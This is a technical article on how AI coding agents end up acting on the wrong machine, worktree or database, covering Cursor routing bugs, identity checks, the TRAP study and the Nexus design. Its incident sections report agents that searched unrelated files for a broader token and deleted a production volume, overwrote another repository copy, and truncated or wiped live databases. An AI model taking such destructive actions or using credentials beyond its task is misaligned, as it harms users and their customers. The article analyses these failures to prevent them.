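Many terminals have a less visible version of the same idea, called shell integration. The shell prints codes that the terminal interprets but doesn't display. Roo Code, a coding agent for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), documents the codes that the editor uses to mark where the prompt, the command and its output start, and where the command ends, with an optional exit code. Microsoft (2023) showed how to add similar codes to the PowerShell prompt so that the terminal can colour failed commands differently. Other codes report the directory, and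 those from the terminal iTerm2 can include the remote user and host, according to Zellij's *Shell Integration (OSC 133 and OSC 633)*. An agent that only reads captured text doesn't see these codes, so the harness has to interpret them and pass on the result.

These reports often stop when the agent logs in to another machine, because the remote shell prints the special prompt or codes only if someone has set them up there. According to VS Code's *Terminal Shell Integration*, its automatic set-up doesn't work through an ordinary SSH session or in a shell started inside another shell. The terminal kitty activates its codes automatically only in shells it starts, and a comment in the code reproduced in kitty's *Shell integration* lists `tmux` and `sudo` among the cases where this doesn't work.

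If no new report arrives, the login may have succeeded, SSH may still be connecting, or it may be waiting for a password. The last report still names the local machine, so the harness should tell the agent that the host is unknown instead of continuing to show `admin1`. Setting up the same prompt on the remote machine helps, but only if the prompt prints the full host name.

A newer standard, the UAPI Group's *UAPI.15 OSC 3008*, deals with nested sessions directly by letting a program signal to the terminal when a remote login, a container or a change of user begins and ends. Each message can include the user, the host name and the machine ID, which identifies one installation of the operating system. The terminal can then track the whole chain, such as a login from `admin1` to a server and a container on that server. The machine ID could distinguish two servers with the same name, unless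 the company had cloned both from one template without resetting the ID.

Terminals have been slow to support these codes. The Linux project systemd invented them, and an earlier version of its specification, *OSC 3008*, notes that no terminal was known to read them. terminfo-dev's *Systemd context (OSC 3008)* now lists GNOME Terminal and a few related programs as supporting them. Every field is optional, and the specification treats the information as a supplement. An agent should use it to notice changes, and still check the host before deleting anything.

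### When the agent cannot read the screen

If an agent captures a blank screen, or a few lines that could belong to several programs, it can learn more without typing into the pane. TUINAUT's wait action pauses and captures the screen again, which is often enough if the program was slow. The agent can also capture earlier lines or include the colours.

The command `tmux display-message -p '#{pane_current_command}'` prints the name of the program running in the foreground of the current pane, or of another pane selected with `-t`, without sending anything to that program. After the refused login, it would have printed `bash`, showing that the next line would go to a local shell. After a successful login, it would print only `ssh`, because tmux can't detect what is running on the other machine.

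If looking isn't enough, the agent can leave the unclear session alone and open a separate one, where it can list running processes or inspect files without the risk of typing into someone's document. But a new tmux pane starts on the machine where tmux is running, even if the old pane was logged in to a server. *Hostname part of cwd (OSC 7) is ignored*, an old bug report by Koblinger, describes a misleading case in GNOME Terminal. A user who logged in to a remote machine, moved to `/etc` and opened a new tab would land in `/etc` on the local machine. Zellij, a program similar to tmux, avoids this by ignoring directories reported from other hosts when it opens new panes.

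Software that calls Linglong directly can make a similar mistake. Each request has to name the machine where its tools should run. The service rejects a name it doesn't recognise, but if a request gives no name, the tools run on the central machine, even if the previous request ran somewhere else. In a new session, the agent should therefore name the host and run its identity check again.

The agent can also ask the person who was using the pane, who may know that a restore is running or that the blank screen is a program waiting for a password. Asking is the best choice when the session holds something the agent can't inspect from outside, such as unsaved text or an open database transaction.

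Pressing Ctrl+C to get back to a prompt signals the running program to stop. During GitLab's repair, this would have ended a database copy that was probably working. Interrupting a file transfer or a software installation can leave it half done. If the pane is logged in to a server, SSH passes Ctrl+C on, and the program running on the server stops.

Ctrl+C can also change which host receives the agent's next command. If SSH is asking for a password, Ctrl+C cancels the login and returns the pane to the local shell. Typing `exit` or pressing Ctrl+D can have the same effect by ending a remote session, and Enter may accept a dialog's default option. An agent should use any of these only when it knows which program will receive the input and what that program will do.

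## Cursor, 2026: commands meant for a remote machine run on the local one

In the tmux examples, the agent's own keystrokes determined which machine received its next command. In May 2026, users of the code editor Cursor reported that agents' commands had started running on another machine without any login or logout. The harness had changed where it sent them.

Cursor's window runs on the user's computer. In Remote SSH mode, the project is on another machine, and the harness sends the agent's commands and file operations there. A parent agent can also hand part of its task to a subagent, and Cursor must send the subagent's commands to the right machine too.

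### A subagent on the wrong machine

The most serious report came from Strojniak (2026), in *[Security] Background subagent silently falls back to local machine execution*. Strojniak was using a Mac to work on a repository on a Linux machine. After more than 30 tool calls, commands began to return exit code zero but no output. Output was clearly getting lost, because even `echo`, which always prints its text back, returned nothing. An empty result from `ls` alone could have meant an empty directory.

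The parent agent then started a subagent in the background and told it to commit and push its changes. The prompt gave the branch and the repository's full path on the Linux machine, `/home/user/work/repo`. The subagent started on the Mac instead, in a folder named `empty-window`, and Cursor showed no error or warning.

The subagent then searched the whole Mac for the repository, which triggered macOS's file-access alerts. It found another copy, on a different branch and with different uncommitted edits, and began to overwrite it. It also tried to commit and push from that copy. Overwriting uncommitted edits is especially risky because Git has no copy of changes that haven't been staged or committed.

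The prompt named a path but no host, so the harness chose the host. The subagent could have worked out that something was wrong, because it was on a Mac and there was no repository at the path in the prompt. Instead, it looked for something similar.

### The parent switches, and a database call goes astray

Another user in Strojniak's thread, gus-at-fsp, had the opposite problem on the same version of Cursor. The subagent ran correctly on the remote machine and left its report there, but when it finished, the parent's commands began running on the user's Mac. The parent reported trouble accessing files, and when the user asked for its current directory, it gave a path on the Mac. One or two calls later, its commands were running on the remote machine again. Commands had not returned empty output beforehand, so this user had no early warning.

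A third user, Sergey, reported that a subagent had queried the wrong database. Sergey's agent reached its project's database through a server that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. When the subagent drifted to the local Mac, its queries went to the database of an unrelated project that was open on the same computer. The queries succeeded and returned normal answers. Sergey counted at least ten cases of drift in three days.

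In *Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity described a similar problem, in which prompts for one project led the agent to read files or run commands in another.

### What Cursor's staff confirmed

Staff told Strojniak they knew about the bug and had found its root cause. They planned to tie each chat session to a fixed workspace identity, which should prevent the fallback to the local machine. They also confirmed that the parent's switch was part of the same issue.

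*Cursor3+Remote ssh extension+degraded performance bug* (2026) explains that when a Remote SSH connection has trouble, the window's workspace context can flip from remote to local, and Cursor then looks up remote paths on the local disk. The user who started the thread had already shown the local lookup with an experiment. Cursor had reported "permission denied" for a file under `/root`, which made no sense on a server whose only user was root. The user created the same folder on the local machine, opened its permissions and tried again. The error changed to "no such file", so Cursor had to be looking at the local disk.

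Users also offered explanations that staff did not confirm. gus-at-fsp suggested that the agent always runs locally and that Cursor has to redirect every call to the remote machine, so any call that isn't redirected runs locally. This fits all the reports, but gus-at-fsp inferred it without inside knowledge of Cursor. Sergey found in the remote machine's logs that the editor opened two sets of connections each time it reconnected, and suspected that the agent's connection could drop while the rest of the editor stayed connected. Sergey also suspected a recent change to the workspace's list of folders. Staff added both observations to their ticket.

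The main fix shipped in version 3.4.20. Staff told Sergey that a second fix, covering all routing including database calls, would follow within days. They promised to announce it in the thread, but the thread contains no such announcement. In June, *Agent switches execution environment from remote Linux to local Windows PowerShell* (lordofpurewhite, 2026) reported the parent's switch again on version 3.5.38. Staff answered that the main fix might not fully cover this case. The user later wrote that an update had solved the problem.

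That is encouraging, but it's one user's experience. Strojniak thought the fault might depend on timing, and such a fault can seem fixed when it just hasn't happened again yet.

### The check that stopped a write

To guard against drift, Sergey had a standing rule that every subagent begin with four steps, which Sergey wrote as `hostname && pwd && whoami && SELECT 1`. The first three print the machine's name, the current directory and the user, and the fourth is a trivial database query. The subagent noticed that it was in the wrong place and stopped. According to Sergey, it would have written to the wrong database without the rule.

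`SELECT 1` can't have revealed that commands were running on the wrong machine, because it returns the number 1 on any working database, and it did so here on the other project's database. The shell commands must have revealed it, since a Mac and an Ubuntu server usually differ in host name, home directory and user. If only the database calls had gone to the wrong machine, all four steps would have looked right and the subagent would have carried on.

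An agent therefore needs a check for each route by which it can make changes. In PostgreSQL, `SELECT current_database()` returns the database's name, but staging and production databases often share a name, so the agent may also need the server's address. In GitLab's case, both servers held the same database, and the useful query would have been `SELECT pg_is_in_recovery()`, which returns false on a primary and true on a secondary.

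### Designing an identity check

Before an agent checks which host it is on, it should get the expected hostname from a source other than the session it is checking, such as the user's instructions or a server list that the company maintains. An agent that runs `hostname` and compares later results with the first one only learns whether the session has moved since. If the session was on the wrong host from the start, the check still passes every time. A parent agent can give its subagents the expected name, but that name will be wrong if the parent got it from its own session after a switch like the one gus-at-fsp saw.

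The answer must also differ between the machines where the agent could plausibly be. For Strojniak, `uname -s` would have been enough, because it prints `Darwin` on a Mac and `Linux` on the server. It would be useless between two Linux machines. Most of the obvious signals can coincide:

| Signal | How two machines can give the same answer |
|---|---|
| Short host name | Staging and production each have a `db1` |
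| Full host name | An administrator copied the setting along with the rest of the machine |
| Directory | Both machines use the same layout, or the path is a standard one such as `/root` |
| User name | Both have the same standard account, such as `ubuntu` or `deploy` |
| Private network address | Two separate networks use the same range of addresses |
| Machine ID | Someone cloned one disk to make both machines and didn't reset the ID |
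| A marker stored in the database | Someone copied production's data to staging, marker included |

Combining several signals can add little, because they often fail together. A cloned server can have the same host name, directories, users and machine ID as the original, so checking all four may be no more reliable than checking one. A signal that cloning doesn't copy is more useful. For example, cloud providers assign each virtual machine its own instance ID, and many let the machine look it up.

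A hostname check sometimes needs to accept several names. Duke University's *Access via AI Agents* explains how to let a coding agent use the university's computing cluster, where commands should run on whichever compute node the scheduler assigns, not on the shared login nodes. To check this, the guide has the agent run `ssh dcc-agent hostname`, which should print the name of a compute node, not one that begins with `dcc-login`. The assigned node can change, so a check that required the previous day's name would stop the agent unnecessarily.

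Finally, the agent must stop if the answer is wrong or missing. Checks should therefore look for the right machine rather than rule out a known wrong one. Suppose a script deletes backups unless the host name is `db1.prod.example.com`. If `hostname` returns nothing, as commands did for Strojniak, the script deletes the backups because the empty text isn't the production name. A script that deletes only if the name is `db1.staging.example.com` would stop.

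After stopping, the agent also shouldn't try to repair the mismatch. If the expected directory is missing, the agent should report what it expected and what it found, without creating the directory or searching for a similar one. Models sometimes don't accept a correct answer, as happened with some of Anthropic's later in 2026, so it's safer for the shell or the harness to make the comparison and refuse to continue.

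### What SSH host keys add

An SSH client checks the other machine's identity before running anything there. The server proves that it holds a private key, and the client compares the matching public key with the one it has stored for that name. By default, the client refuses to connect if the key has changed. This check is stronger than running `hostname`, because a machine can't pass it just by printing the right text. The client also keeps the expected key on its own side, so a mix-up at the other end can't alter it.

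The file is reliable only if its first entry is correct, and people often accept that entry without comparing the key to anything. A cloned machine that wasn't given new keys will pass as the original. The key also identifies only the SSH server, not the container, database or directory that a command will change.

Duke's settings for agents turn this protection off for the compute node by setting `StrictHostKeyChecking no` and sending the record of known keys to `/dev/null`, which discards it. Duke doesn't give a reason, but the alias can lead to a different node each time, and a changed key would otherwise block the connection. The separate connection to the login node doesn't use these settings, so SSH's normal checks still apply there by default. For the compute node, the agent depends on Duke's script to pick the right one.

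Checking host keys would not have helped Strojniak, because the subagent's commands ran on the Mac itself and involved no SSH connection to check. The Mac may well have verified the Linux server correctly at the start of the session.

### When a check is out of date

An identity check describes the session only at the moment it runs. In gus-at-fsp's case, the parent agent switched machines and switched back within a few calls, so checks before the first switch and after the second could both have passed while the commands between them ran on the Mac.

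Checking immediately before the change narrows the gap, but it doesn't help if the harness handles the check and the change differently. The forum thread started by reiz_fizz (2026), *Shell tool working_directory parameter silently ignored in multi-root workspaces*, describes a July 2026 case. Cursor's shell tool has a `working_directory` setting that lets the agent choose where a command runs, but Cursor often ignored it in workspaces with several folders. One user had two worktrees, which are separate working folders of the same Git repository, each on its own branch. Commands that only showed the current folder and branch often ran in the right worktree, while commands that made changes and needed the user's approval ran in the other one.

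A `git reset --hard` and a merge, both meant for the branch `feature`, rewrote `dev` instead. Git's log of branch movements showed what had happened, and the remote repository was unaffected only because it rejected the push that followed. The agent could have checked where it was, got a correct answer, and still changed the wrong branch with its next command.

It isn't clear why Cursor treated the commands differently. This user linked the fault to commands that needed approval. Another user in the thread linked it to commands without full permissions, and *Shell `working_directory` parameter doesn't affect things inside the sandbox* reports it for sandboxed commands on version 3.18.9, from late August. Under any of these explanations, a read-only command may take a different path through the harness from the change it is supposed to protect.

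### Joining the check to the action

The agent can close this gap by putting the check and the change in a single command:

```
[ "$(hostname -f)" = "db1.staging.example.com" ] && rm -r /srv/app/backups
```

Before deleting the files, the shell compares its own host name with the expected one. If they differ, or if `hostname` returns nothing, it skips the deletion. The harness sends the check and the deletion to one shell as a single line, so it can't send them to different machines.

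If a semicolon replaced the `&&`, the shell would delete the backups whatever the result of the comparison. The comparison controls only the command directly after `&&`, so another command added after a semicolon would run on any host.

For the worktree problem, the user recommended using `git -C` with the full path, which tells Git where to work, and checking the folder and branch in the same command. Cursor's staff endorsed a simpler form, `cd /absolute/path && command`. This also provides a weak check that the command is on the right machine, since `cd` fails if the directory doesn't exist there. `cd /home/user/work/repo` would probably have failed on Strojniak's Mac, but a path under `/root` might exist on two different Linux machines, and `cd` would then succeed on either.

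Database calls need the check inside the query, because a shell command can't show which database a separate tool is connected to. In PostgreSQL, a deletion can include the condition `current_database() = 'app_staging'` so that it removes nothing from a database with another name. The query still succeeds, so the agent has to check the deleted row count to learn that nothing was deleted.

### Naming the target in every call

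Duke's instructions require agents to name the target explicitly by sending every remote command as `ssh dcc-agent '<command>'`. The agent can add a host name check inside the quotes. The quotes should be single, because with double quotes the local shell would fill in the local machine's name before connecting, and the check would fail even on the right server.

Duke keeps the connection open for 30 minutes after the last command, and later commands reuse it. This saves time and keeps the agent on the same node. But if someone changes which machine the alias points to, the agent may keep reaching the old one until the connection closes.

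Naming the target explicitly works only if the harness runs the command there. To keep commands from switching to the local machine, Cursor's staff recommended setting `working_directory` to a full remote path in every call, which they said would force the command to run on the remote machine. gus-at-fsp had found that this worked. For Sergey, it worked for about five to ten subagents after each restart, and then commands started running locally again.

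The `working_directory` setting also had a fault that could make a command run in the wrong directory even on the right machine. In mbraak's *`Shell` tool does not reliably honor `working_directory`* (2026), staff first asked whether the model might be filling in the setting wrongly. They then checked the logged requests and found that the model had sent the right directory every time. Cursor had received it but had run the command in the main project folder.

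Cursor's output also made it look as if the setting had worked. After each command, Cursor reported the directory the agent had requested as the current directory, even if the command had run elsewhere. One user in reiz_fizz's thread described an agent that asked for the history of some files. Git searched the wrong repository and returned nothing, but the output named the right directory, so the files appeared to have no history. Including `pwd` in the same command would have shown the real location.

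In *CRITICAL BUG*, a Cursor user was running commands as root on several machines through MCP servers. Calls that named the second server went to the first because the tools had similar names. Staff replied that at least one other user had the same problem, and suggested running one server at a time or giving the servers less similar names.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
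| Separate check, then the change | A session that is already on the wrong host | A switch before the next call, or different routing for the change |
| Check and change in one command | A wrong host at the moment of the change | Machines that give the same answer, and tools that don't go through that shell |
| Target named in every call | A forgotten login or a leftover directory | A wrong name, or a harness that ignores the name |

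The last two methods work well together, because the joined check tests whether the harness used the explicit target. Neither needs an extra model call. For a command that only lists files, the name alone is usually enough.

### From a misplaced result to a wrong change

A result from the wrong place does no damage until the agent acts on it. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, divide the path from one to the other into four stages:

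1. A genuine result from one context reaches an agent working in another.
2. The agent responds with an action that is wrong for its own task.
3. The software that carries out actions accepts it.
4. The action leaves files, records or other lasting data in the wrong state.

In one of their examples, an agent has to cancel order 2941 but receives the status of order 1837, which another task had looked up. Nobody has altered the result, and it is correct for order 1837, but the agent cancels that order instead of 2941.

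The researchers reproduced such mix-ups in a sandbox with eight models, three agent frameworks and seven kinds of task, including email, banking and server administration. On average, 65% of runs ended with the wrong data changed. The misplaced result nearly always reached the model, and the software accepted nearly every wrong action, so the outcome depended mostly on the second stage, when the model either acted on the result or didn't. The average failure rate at that stage was 2% for Claude Opus 5 and 97% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The framework made little difference.

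These results concern misplaced answers in general, not terminals, but one part of the study resembles an outdated identity check. In a file-sharing task, the researchers gave agents a result about the right file that was no longer true. In 22 of 24 combinations of model and framework, every run ended in an error. Qwen3.8-Max had rejected every result about the wrong file in this task, but it accepted every outdated result about the right one.

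Warnings helped only partly. In tests with GPT-5.5, labels showing that a result was very old cut the error rate from 100% to 60%, and an explicit notice that someone had withdrawn the permission cut it to 20%. These figures are rough because each setting had about ten runs, but a model can evidently go ahead despite a clear warning.

Zhi and colleagues then moved the decision from the model to the software around it. One safeguard gave every tool call an identifier and rejected any result that belonged to a different call, which stopped the mix-up at the first stage. A second attached a single-use ticket to each result, and a third recorded the version of the data behind a result and refused changes based on an old version. The last two let the model see the result and even choose the wrong action, but blocked that action at the third stage. All three brought errors to zero without blocking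 legitimate actions, though the researchers tested them mainly with one model and framework on email and file-sharing tasks.

Matching results to calls would not have caught Cursor's fault. When Strojniak's subagent listed files, the list it received did come from its own request, but the request had gone to the wrong computer. To catch this, the harness has to record which environment each call belongs to and check, before running the call, that it will run there.

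### Binding each action to an environment

Cursor's planned fix takes this approach by tying a chat session to one workspace identity for as long as the session lasts. But this doesn't determine what Cursor should do when it can't reach the remote machine. Strojniak asked for Cursor to show an explicit error in that case and refuse to start the subagent. This stops the task, which is annoying but far easier to fix than a half-overwritten repository.

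*Nexus* (Nexilume Research, 2026) describes a system built around this kind of binding. It lets an agent on one machine act on computers and phones that its user has selected, and a command for a computer goes through these steps:

1. The owner pairs the computer with the service in advance, and the service stores its public key.
2. When the user starts a task, they select the computer and choose which operations the agent may perform on it. Nexus stores both choices with the task.
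3. The computer connects to the service and proves its identity by signing a challenge with its private key.
4. For each action, the service checks the selected computer and the permissions again before it sends the command.
5. The computer checks that the command matches its permission, and rejects messages that are old or repeated.

Under Nexus's design, a browser action returns an error if the selected computer is offline or the browser session has gone, and Nexus doesn't use another device. Linglong, by contrast, falls back on its central machine when a request doesn't name a machine.

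Repeating the check for every action also stops some actions based on outdated information. In six trials, the researchers let an agent read a file, withdrew its permission and then had it try to write. Nexus blocked the write each time. For browsers, Nexus numbers each observation of a page and rejects any action not based on the latest one. Without a new observation, it can't detect whether the page has changed since the last one.

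Ten test workflows that combined a computer and an Android phone also produced the expected files. None of these trials tested whether Nexus could choose correctly between two similar machines, or whether a command would go to another machine if a connection were cut. The computer software and the emulated phone ran on the same physical machine. The design directly addresses Cursor's fault, but the experiments don't show how well it would work against a similar fault.

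If the user selects production by mistake at the start, Nexus's binding keeps the agent on production. Even on the right computer, the agent's file operations stay within the chosen folder, but its shell commands can reach everything the account can. If the connection fails after a command has taken effect but before the computer has saved the result, Nexus cannot determine whether the command ran.

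A simpler version needs no new platform. In *How to remote/SSH access under Antigravity 2.0?*, a user describes giving the agent a tool called `run_on_server`. The program behind the tool runs on the remote machine, and the agent's computer connects to it over SSH. If the connection fails, the tool cannot run the command locally instead. The agent still has its local shell, so the user added a filter there in case the agent fails to use the tool during a long session.

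An identity check is worth keeping even with a binding in place, because it tests the real location instead of relying on the harness's record of it. Cursor's staff gave Sergey the same advice while the second fix was still pending.

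## PocketOS, 2026: a staging task deletes the production database

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs bookings and payments for car rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent working on the company's staging environment deleted the production database. The agent was running in Cursor, but it sent its request from the right computer, so the routing fault described above played no part. The agent specified exactly which storage volume to delete at Railway, the company's hosting provider, and that volume held the production data.

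### Two accounts of the deletion

Most of the story comes from the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task when it met a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail didn't match what a service expected. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume. It looked for an API token, a key that lets software give orders to Railway, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. It then sent Railway this instruction:

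```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The deletion took nine seconds. Railway published its account a few days later in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the request but differ on the token and the backups.

| Point | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Why the agent deleted a volume | To fix a credential mismatch in staging | To fix "something unrelated" |
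| The token | Made for managing web domains, with no warning that it could do more | Had access to the whole account, the widest type available |
| Narrower tokens | Did not exist | Existed, but Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious |
| Backups | Deleted with the volume | Looked unavailable to the customer, but Railway also keeps off-site copies |

Only Crane describes the staging task, the file that held the token and the rules the agent was working under. Railway could confirm the request that reached it, but presumably not what happened on PocketOS's computer. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

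Crane posted on 25 April that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, and the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* also gives the date as 24 April.

Reports differ more on how much PocketOS recovered, because Crane wrote his post before the recovery. At that point he had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some customers had people arriving to collect cars that Saturday and no record of who they were. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data, so PocketOS was missing those three months of data for about three days. Abdelwahab wrote that PocketOS had all of it back, and Tom's Hardware described the recovery as apparently complete. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) still gave the old backup as the outcome a week later,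 but also quoted Railway saying that it had restored the data.

### Four errors in one request

The agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not verified this. It specified the volume explicitly, but the identifier was a string of letters and digits that didn't indicate the environment. Neither account explains where the agent got the identifier. A check of the host's identity would have passed because the agent was on the correct computer. The agent needed to look up which service and environment used the volume.

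Crane had created the token to add and remove domains, but it could also delete volumes. He wrote that he would never have stored it if he had known that.

Railway's API also required no confirmation and allowed no undo. Someone who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. An earlier post by Abdelwahab shows that a function scheduled the deletion for later if a delay setting was on and certain details, such as the user, were present. Otherwise, it deleted the volume at once.

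Finally, the backups were stored with the data. Railway's *Backups* lists as a limitation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway tells PostgreSQL users that these backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against losing the volume, and that they need a separate export for that. PocketOS still got its data back, but for more than 30 hours its founder didn't know whether he would.

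A lookup would have prevented the request, a narrower token might have blocked it, a delay would have made the deletion reversible, and a separate backup would have limited the loss. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions and backup deletions. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after accidentally replacing a database volume. The reply indicated that the delay covers deleting a volume but apparently not wiping one.

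### What the agent's confession can show

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats the reply as testimony and calls it "the agent on the record, in writing".

Anyone with the session log could check some of the reply, such as the statement that the model had looked nothing up. The model could report this because it presumably still had the session's commands and their output in its context.

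The agent's account of its reasons is much weaker evidence. A language model answers a question like Crane's by generating new text from the conversation so far, which by then included the deletion and a demand for an explanation. "I guessed" fits the commands, but anyone reading the log could have suggested it. The model may have assumed that the volume belonged to staging, or it may have produced the request without anything like an assumption. Text it wrote before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane published none.

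The rule the agent quoted in its confession prohibits "destructive/irreversible git commands", but deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command. The agent reasonably extended the rule to cover the deletion afterwards. Its quoting the rule shows that the rule was available to it, but doesn't show that it had applied the rule beforehand and decided to break it.

Confessions like this are not rare. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, then admitted when questioned to running unauthorised commands. Investigators have to rely on evidence other than the confession. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* reports that every part of the company's database managed by Prisma, a tool for defining and changing a database's structure, was empty, while a part managed by other software was intact. A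 command to drop the whole database would have removed both, so the company concluded that someone or something had run a Prisma command.

### The same mistake with a staging-only token

Least privilege means giving a session only the permissions its task requires. It limits the damage an agent can do when it acts on a false belief, though it doesn't make the agent's beliefs more accurate.

Railway's *Public API* describes a "project token" that works in only one environment of one project. Suppose the agent had found one for staging and made the same mistake:

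1. The agent sends the same `volumeDelete` request, with the identifier of the production volume.
2. Railway looks up the token and finds that it is valid only for staging.
3. The volume belongs to production, so Railway refuses the request and deletes nothing.
4. The agent receives an error, which under Railway's documented format would include roughly this:

```
{"errors": [{"message": "Not Authorized",
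   "extensions": {"code": "INTERNAL_SERVER_ERROR"}}],
 "data": null}
```

Production survives, even though the agent makes the same mistake. If the identifier had belonged to a staging volume, the token would presumably have allowed the deletion, and PocketOS would have lost test data.

The agent could still misread the refusal. Railway sends it with HTTP status 200, the web's usual code for success, and `curl`, which the agent used, normally ends with exit code zero after such a response. An agent that checks only the exit code would treat the volume as deleted. One that checks only the error code might treat the refusal as a server fault and try again. Neither mistake harms production, but the agent has to read the message to find out that it lacks permission.

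The main danger is that the agent might then look for a stronger token, since the agent at PocketOS responded to a credential problem by searching other files. A staging-only token protects production only if the agent can't also reach a production token, so least privilege has to cover everything the agent's account can read, including old settings files.

Railway's *Public API Reference* already described tokens limited to a single environment in January 2026, three months before the deletion, so Crane was wrong to write that every Railway token was "effectively root". But he had a point about limiting tokens by operation, since Railway's documentation describes no token that can only change domains. If Crane needed to manage production's domains, even the narrowest token might have been able to delete production's volume, so he would have had to keep it somewhere the agent couldn't read.

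### Permissions that change without any sign on the screen

Nothing in the agent's terminal showed what the domain token could do. Sometimes a session's permissions also change while the agent is using it.

The blog post *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* describes a test of this from February 2026. The author ran OpenClaw, an agent that takes instructions by WhatsApp, around the clock on a small computer and gave it a GitHub token for a single repository. The author also connected to that computer with Visual Studio Code to write and debug programs, and had turned off SSH key forwarding so that the agent couldn't use the keys.

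In a tmux session, the author asked the agent to copy an unrelated private repository. The copy failed because Git tried to get a login through a socket, a local channel between programs, and nothing was listening on it. Later the author reconnected the editor to work on something else and repeated the request. This time the agent copied the whole repository, including a file named `INTERNAL_ONLY.md`.

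The difference was the editor's connection. While Visual Studio Code is connected, it makes the owner's GitHub login available through that socket to any program running under the same user on that computer. Nobody had given the agent a new token, and its prompt, user name and directory would have looked the same both times. The owner, working in another window, had no sign of the difference either.

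An agent that tries something and fails therefore learns only that it lacked permission at that moment. The author suggests running agents on a separate machine, or signing out of GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant whose login set up this channel. A separate user account for the agent should also work, because the socket serves the owner's account. Hiding the owner's credentials from the agent is more reliable than expecting it to notice when they appear.

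### A database reset in July 2026

In the PocketOS case, the instruction was plainly destructive, but its target was hard to identify. Three months later, a developer lost a live database to a command that sounded harmless.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* dates the case to 28 July. The details come from the developer's Reddit post, which Antipov (2026) retells in Russian in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database, which Supabase hosted, and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure. About ten minutes later, the data was gone.

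The agent had run `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma records structural changes in files called migrations. To work out the structure these files produce, versions before Prisma 8 replay them in a second, disposable database called the shadow database. Prisma's own article, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run, without confirmation.

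The agent gave the live database's address in the option `--shadow-database-url`, so Prisma wiped that database and began rebuilding it from outdated migrations. The reset affected all 22 tables, which held almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison pages, and the site's users and reviews. Two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

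Here the agent itself reported that the database was destroyed and took the blame, so the developer could start the recovery immediately. But its report is no better than the PocketOS confession as evidence of why the agent chose that address.

Prisma already had a safeguard against agents wiping databases. Since version 6.15.0, it has detected several popular coding agents and asked for explicit confirmation before they run commands such as `prisma migrate reset --force` (Prisma, 2025). The July agent ran a different command, one with "diff" in its name. A filter for words like "delete" or "reset" would also have missed it.

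Prisma 8 works out migrations without a shadow database, so there is no longer a disposable database to confuse with a real one. It also stores a marker in each database with its schema version, and refuses to run a migration that starts from a different version. Madden writes that this catches a wrong connection string. It often does, but if staging and production have the same version, the migration can run on either.

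### When a setting's name hides the target

Programs usually connect to their database using a connection string, a line of text that contains the server's address, the database's name and often a user name and password. Developers store this string under a name such as `DATABASE_URL`, and commands and scripts refer to it only by that name.

The name is a label somebody typed, and it need not match the value. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, on 13 July 2026 the software engineer Bruno Lemos asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to generate sample data for local testing. The agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up that executed `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`, which empties the users table and every table that refers to it. Emptying tables is normal in a test database, but the project's test database address pointed to the live database.

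An invented setting shows how little there is to notice:

```
TEST_DATABASE_URL=postgresql://app:PASSWORD@db-7f3a.example.com/app
```

An agent that sees only `TEST_DATABASE_URL` in the test code has good reason to think the clean-up is safe. Reading the variable's value helps only if the agent knows which database `db-7f3a` is. Even a correct name may be ambiguous. Replit warns users that an app may be using a `DATABASE_URL` they added themselves instead of the built-in database.

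Before a destructive test, an agent should look up the connection string that the name refers to and compare its server and database with a list that the user trusts. It should print only the server and database, because printing the whole string would put the password into the model's context. The tests can also run this check first and exit if it fails.

A connection string contains both a database's address and the credentials to change it, so one wrong value gave Lemos's tests the wrong database and permission to change it. If the test user has a separate password that works only on the test server, a login to the wrong address will be refused. This protection fails if someone pastes in the whole production string, including the password, so the production password should not be anywhere in the project.

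### Does least privilege get in the way of repairs?

Narrow permissions can prolong an outage if an agent has to wait for access to the production service it is repairing. Restricted tokens can also be hard to use. In *GraphQL API Authentication Error*, timolegros wanted the most restrictive Railway token for safety, but it didn't work for the request. On the forum's advice, timolegros switched to an account token, which worked. In another thread, pascal asked for a restricted token and got the same advice. Madden admits that many people give agents their production credentials for convenience, especially on small projects.

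But much of repair work is finding the fault, which rarely requires permission to change anything. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) describes a Supabase tool that lets agents search a production project's logs with read-only queries. An agent can use it to look for error spikes and then propose a repair.

When the agent needs to make the change, its user can grant access for that task and let it expire. Railway now tells agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job. It also offers logins that expire after an hour unless renewed. The program requests one of three access levels, and the user chooses which projects to share with it. This takes a little longer than leaving a powerful token on disk, and it requires someone to be available, which may be a problem overnight.

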